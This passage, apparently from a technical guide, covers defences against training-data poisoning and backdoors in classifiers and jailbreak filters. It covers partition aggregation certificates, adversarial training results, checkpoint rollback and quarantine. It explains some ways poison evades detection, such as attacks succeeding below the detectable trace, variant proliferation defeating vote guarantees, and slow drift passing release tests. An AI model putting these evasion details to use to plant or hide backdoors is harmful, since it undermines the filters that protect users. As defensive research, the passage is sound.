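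where $\Delta f$ is the change that the poison causes in the prediction for an input with the trigger. The distance between that input and the poisoned examples is $r$, and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the trace becomes 25 times weaker for the same change in the prediction. In experiments with deep networks, Granziol also found that attacks began to succeed with less poison than it took to make the trace visible. However, spectral signatures measure variation in a network's features, so his proof doesn't show that they must miss the same poison.

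Genuine new attacks can look suspicious to these filters too. A new type of jailbreak, expanded from 10 submissions to 300 similar examples, may form exactly the kind of small, separate group that activation clustering looks for. Deleting every such group would stop the classifier from learning the attacks it most needs to learn. It is safer to send them to a person for review, starting with groups that come from a single source. This won't catch a poisoned submission that is also a real jailbreak, so the reviewer needs to check the generated examples as well. (The defences that Huang and colleagues tested look for hidden instructions and cover only that kind of attack.)

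### Training separate models and letting them vote

Partition aggregation limits how many models a poisoned example can influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into $k$ separate parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. It trains one model on each part and outputs the class predicted by the most models. The hash depends only on the example, so adding one example changes one part and the model trained on it.

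This gives a certificate, a guaranteed number of poisoned examples that a prediction will survive:

$$\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

$n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class and $n_{c'}$ is the number for another class. Ties go to the class with the lower index, so the $\mathbb{1}$ term adds a vote to any other class that would win a tie. The brackets mean rounding down.

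Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so 15 of them tie the vote at 25 to 25. The prediction stays the same with up to 15 poisoned examples if it wins ties, and up to 14 if it loses them. These numbers are for added or removed examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another that may land in a different part of the training data.

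The guarantee applies to each prediction separately and means only that the prediction won't change, whether or not it is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger works only when the training data is poisoned.

Accuracy drops because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The last column below gives the number of poisoned examples at which half the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

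| Images | Models | Clean accuracy | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 70%, and the guarantee covered nine poisoned examples out of 50,000, or about 0.02%. The poisoning attacks described earlier typically poisoned 0.5% or more of the training data. Using more models raised the guarantee on handwritten digits but lowered it on CIFAR-10, where the individual models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

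The method loses much less accuracy if an attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the unlabeled images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 models, this version had a clean accuracy of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels. It requires trustworthy inputs, so it doesn't suit cases where attackers send the inputs. It fits better where the main risk is false reports from users about inputs the operator already has.

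Other versions divide the data differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, to improve the guarantee. Bagging trains each model on a random sample and gives a probabilistic guarantee. There may be little room for a fundamentally better method. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its models need as few training examples as possible.

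#### When one submission reaches many models

Proliferation breaks the guarantee if the operator hashes each generated example separately. Thirty variants of one submission, spread at random over 50 parts, will reach about 23 of them ($50\,(1-0.98^{30})$), which is enough to overturn a vote of 40 to 10. The 300 examples in the earlier calculation would reach nearly all 50.

To prevent this, the operator can hash the original submission's identifier and put all its variants in the same part. The certificate is then measured in poisoned submissions, or in accounts if the operator hashes the account's identifier instead. Each variant must depend on only one submission, so the language model that writes the variants must not use submissions from other parts. The 50 models also can't all start from an earlier model that may be poisoned, because they would all inherit its faults.

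This fix slows the response to real attacks. Ten submissions of a new jailbreak would reach at most 10 of the 50 models, and the other 40 could outvote them. The operator can still train all 50 models on examples written by its own testers, because the guarantee only has to cover untrusted data.

### Does adversarial training protect against poisoning?

Adversarial training can protect against slightly altered training images that still have correct labels. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that

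$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\le\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D),$$

where $D$ is the original data and $\hat D$ the poisoned data. The left side is the average loss on the original data, and the right side is the average worst-case loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the poisoned data. If the attacker moved each image by at most $\epsilon$, the original image lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one. A model that does well on everything within that distance therefore also does well on the original.

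Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit the theory. Six attacks altered the training images by up to 8/255 per pixel value. Normal training then gave clean accuracies between 9.4% and 61.4%, down from 94.6%, while adversarial training with PGD gave 82.8% to 86.7%. Random noise of the same size barely helped. Without poisoning, adversarial training gave 85.2%, so an operator who is never attacked loses about nine points of accuracy. The proof also requires correct labels and a known limit on each change, and it doesn't cover new text written to poison a filter.

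Adversarial training can also make backdoor attacks more effective. Weng and colleagues added a small patch to images from one class, without changing their labels, until 5% of the training data carried it. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. They suggest that robust networks rely more on clear, consistent features, such as a patch that always appears with the same class. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of their paper favoured the narrower conclusion that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with a class, over the claim that adversarial robustness and backdoor robustness generally conflict.

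Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the result depends on the type and strength of the attacks used in training, which explains much of the disagreement. Training on moderately strong attacks that change pixel values made a patch backdoor stronger. The backdoor still worked every time at a strength of 12/255 and almost never at 16/255, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Training on attacks that shift pixels around stopped the patch with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy, probably because they distort the patch. It didn't work well against a faint pattern blended into the whole image, which training on pixel-value attacks did stop.

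The table compares results on CIFAR-10. The first row shows clean accuracy (higher is better), and the other rows show how often the backdoor worked.

| Poison | Attacks used in training | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to all images (Tao and colleagues) | Pixel values | 9.4–61.4% accurate | 82.8–86.7% accurate |
| Patch (Weng and colleagues) | Pixel values | 64.1% success | 99.9% success |
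| Patch (Gao and colleagues) | Pixel positions | 100% success | 3.0% success |
| Blended pattern (Gao and colleagues) | Pixel values | 98.5% success | 4.6% success |

An operator doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of attack in training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%, and one blended pattern still worked 22.9% of the time.

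Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning. At each step, they split a batch into simulated poison and simulated targets. They alter the poison so that training on it would make the model misclassify the targets, then train the model on both groups with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a strong attack on single target images from 90% to 0%, but with only 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

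Geiping and colleagues' method cut the success rate of feature collision attacks from 100% to 10% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6%. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut the success rate to 5% but lowered accuracy to 77.8%. To defend against patch backdoors, Geiping and colleagues pasted pieces of other images into training images, which reduced the success rate from 69.9% to 25.8% for a noisy patch and from 79.7% to 25.6% for a logo, with almost no loss of accuracy. Pasting in random noise worked about as well against the noisy patch, but the logo still succeeded 66% of the time. The defence therefore worked best when the simulated patches resembled the real one.

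Granziol's work, from February 2026, is the most recent of these studies. He adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert^2 .$$

This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, much as adversarial training does. For kernel ridge regression, he proves that a larger $\kappa$ always reduces the model's ability to fit its training data. The table shows his results for a deep image network with 2% of the training data poisoned.

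| Penalty $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Backdoor success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Backdoor success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty, longer training raised accuracy by about four points but also raised the backdoor's success rate from 6.6% to 70.7%. Granziol argues that longer training improves the trade-off, but the table shows only a small improvement. Training for 450 epochs with the middle penalty gave about the same backdoor success rate as 90 epochs with the weakest penalty, and accuracy was 1.4 points higher. An operator who tests for backdoors early and then keeps training would need to test again.

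All these experiments use images, so an operator of a text or malware filter can't assume that adversarial training will protect the filter from poisoning, or that it will make backdoors worse. To find out, the operator would have to plant harmless test backdoors in a copy of the training data and compare a filter trained normally on that copy with one trained adversarially.

### Retraining from a trusted checkpoint

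An operator who finds poisoned data should remove it and retrain from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before the model trained on that data. Training the suspect model further, or distilling a new model from it, could preserve a backdoor.

The most recent checkpoint before an attack was discovered may not be old enough to restore safely. Suppose an account poisoned version 5 of a filter, and the provenance record shows that its first submission entered the training data for version 3. The last checkpoint trained without the account's data is version 2. The operator also has to remove everything derived from the account's submissions, including generated variants and copies in the replay buffer, and check any labels that version 3 or 4 assigned to other inputs.

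The new filter then has to relearn the attacks that versions 3 to 5 had learned, using the remaining examples. This is easier if the operator has stored each update's accepted data separately.

A robust starting model may also limit the damage from later poisoning. Geiping and colleagues trained a base model with their defence, then retrained its last layer normally on poisoned data. The feature collision attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an undefended model. They retrained only the last layer, so the result is weak evidence about updates that change the whole network.

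Without a trusted checkpoint, the operator can train from scratch on checked data or try to repair the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that repair methods usually need access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. One method is to estimate what the trigger looks like, add it to images from every class, and fine-tune the model on them with the correct labels, so that the trigger no longer helps to predict any class.

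Weng and colleagues found that repair worked better on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complicated backdoor pattern from 92.7% to 1.2% in such a network, and from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained one. The normally trained network's poisoned examples had false labels, so the comparison isn't exact. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a repair method based on distillation cut average backdoor success to 7.8% and kept clean accuracy at 88.2%. It gave less protection than their combined adversarial training, but accuracy was 6.6 points higher. A repair that works against known test triggers may leave other backdoors in place, so a trusted checkpoint is still safer.

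### How long to wait, and how old the trusted data can be

Quarantine gives reviewers time to find poison, but it also delays the fix for real attacks. If a new jailbreak succeeds 500 times a day, a two-week quarantine allows 7,000 more successes. The operator could instead release a temporary update trained on examples that its own testers wrote, and keep the outside submissions in quarantine. After the review, the operator would train the permanent update from the trusted checkpoint, so faults in the temporary update would not carry over. Releasing the temporary update in stages can limit the damage if it is faulty.

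A frozen set of trusted benign examples involves a similar compromise. If the operator collected it before an attack began and nobody can alter it, an attacker can't plant a backdoor by adding harmless-looking files to it. Tao and colleagues also found that adding clean images to altered training data improved accuracy. But the set does not stop poison that enters among the examples labeled as attacks, and it becomes out of date. If a filter is tested only on last year's prompts, the operator may not notice if it flags every question about a product released last month.

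The operator can keep the frozen test set and add a newer one, with human review and a limit on how much each source contributes. The frozen set can help detect slow poisoning. Suppose an attacker raises the false-positive rate on legal questions by 0.3 percentage points with each update, and the release test allows an increase of 0.5 points over the previous version. Every update passes, but after ten updates the rate has risen by three points. Comparing each new version with the first one on the same frozen questions would reveal the increase.

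If false alarms rise only on the newer set, ordinary traffic may have changed, or some of the new examples labeled benign may be attacks. The operator should check the flagged examples before training on them.
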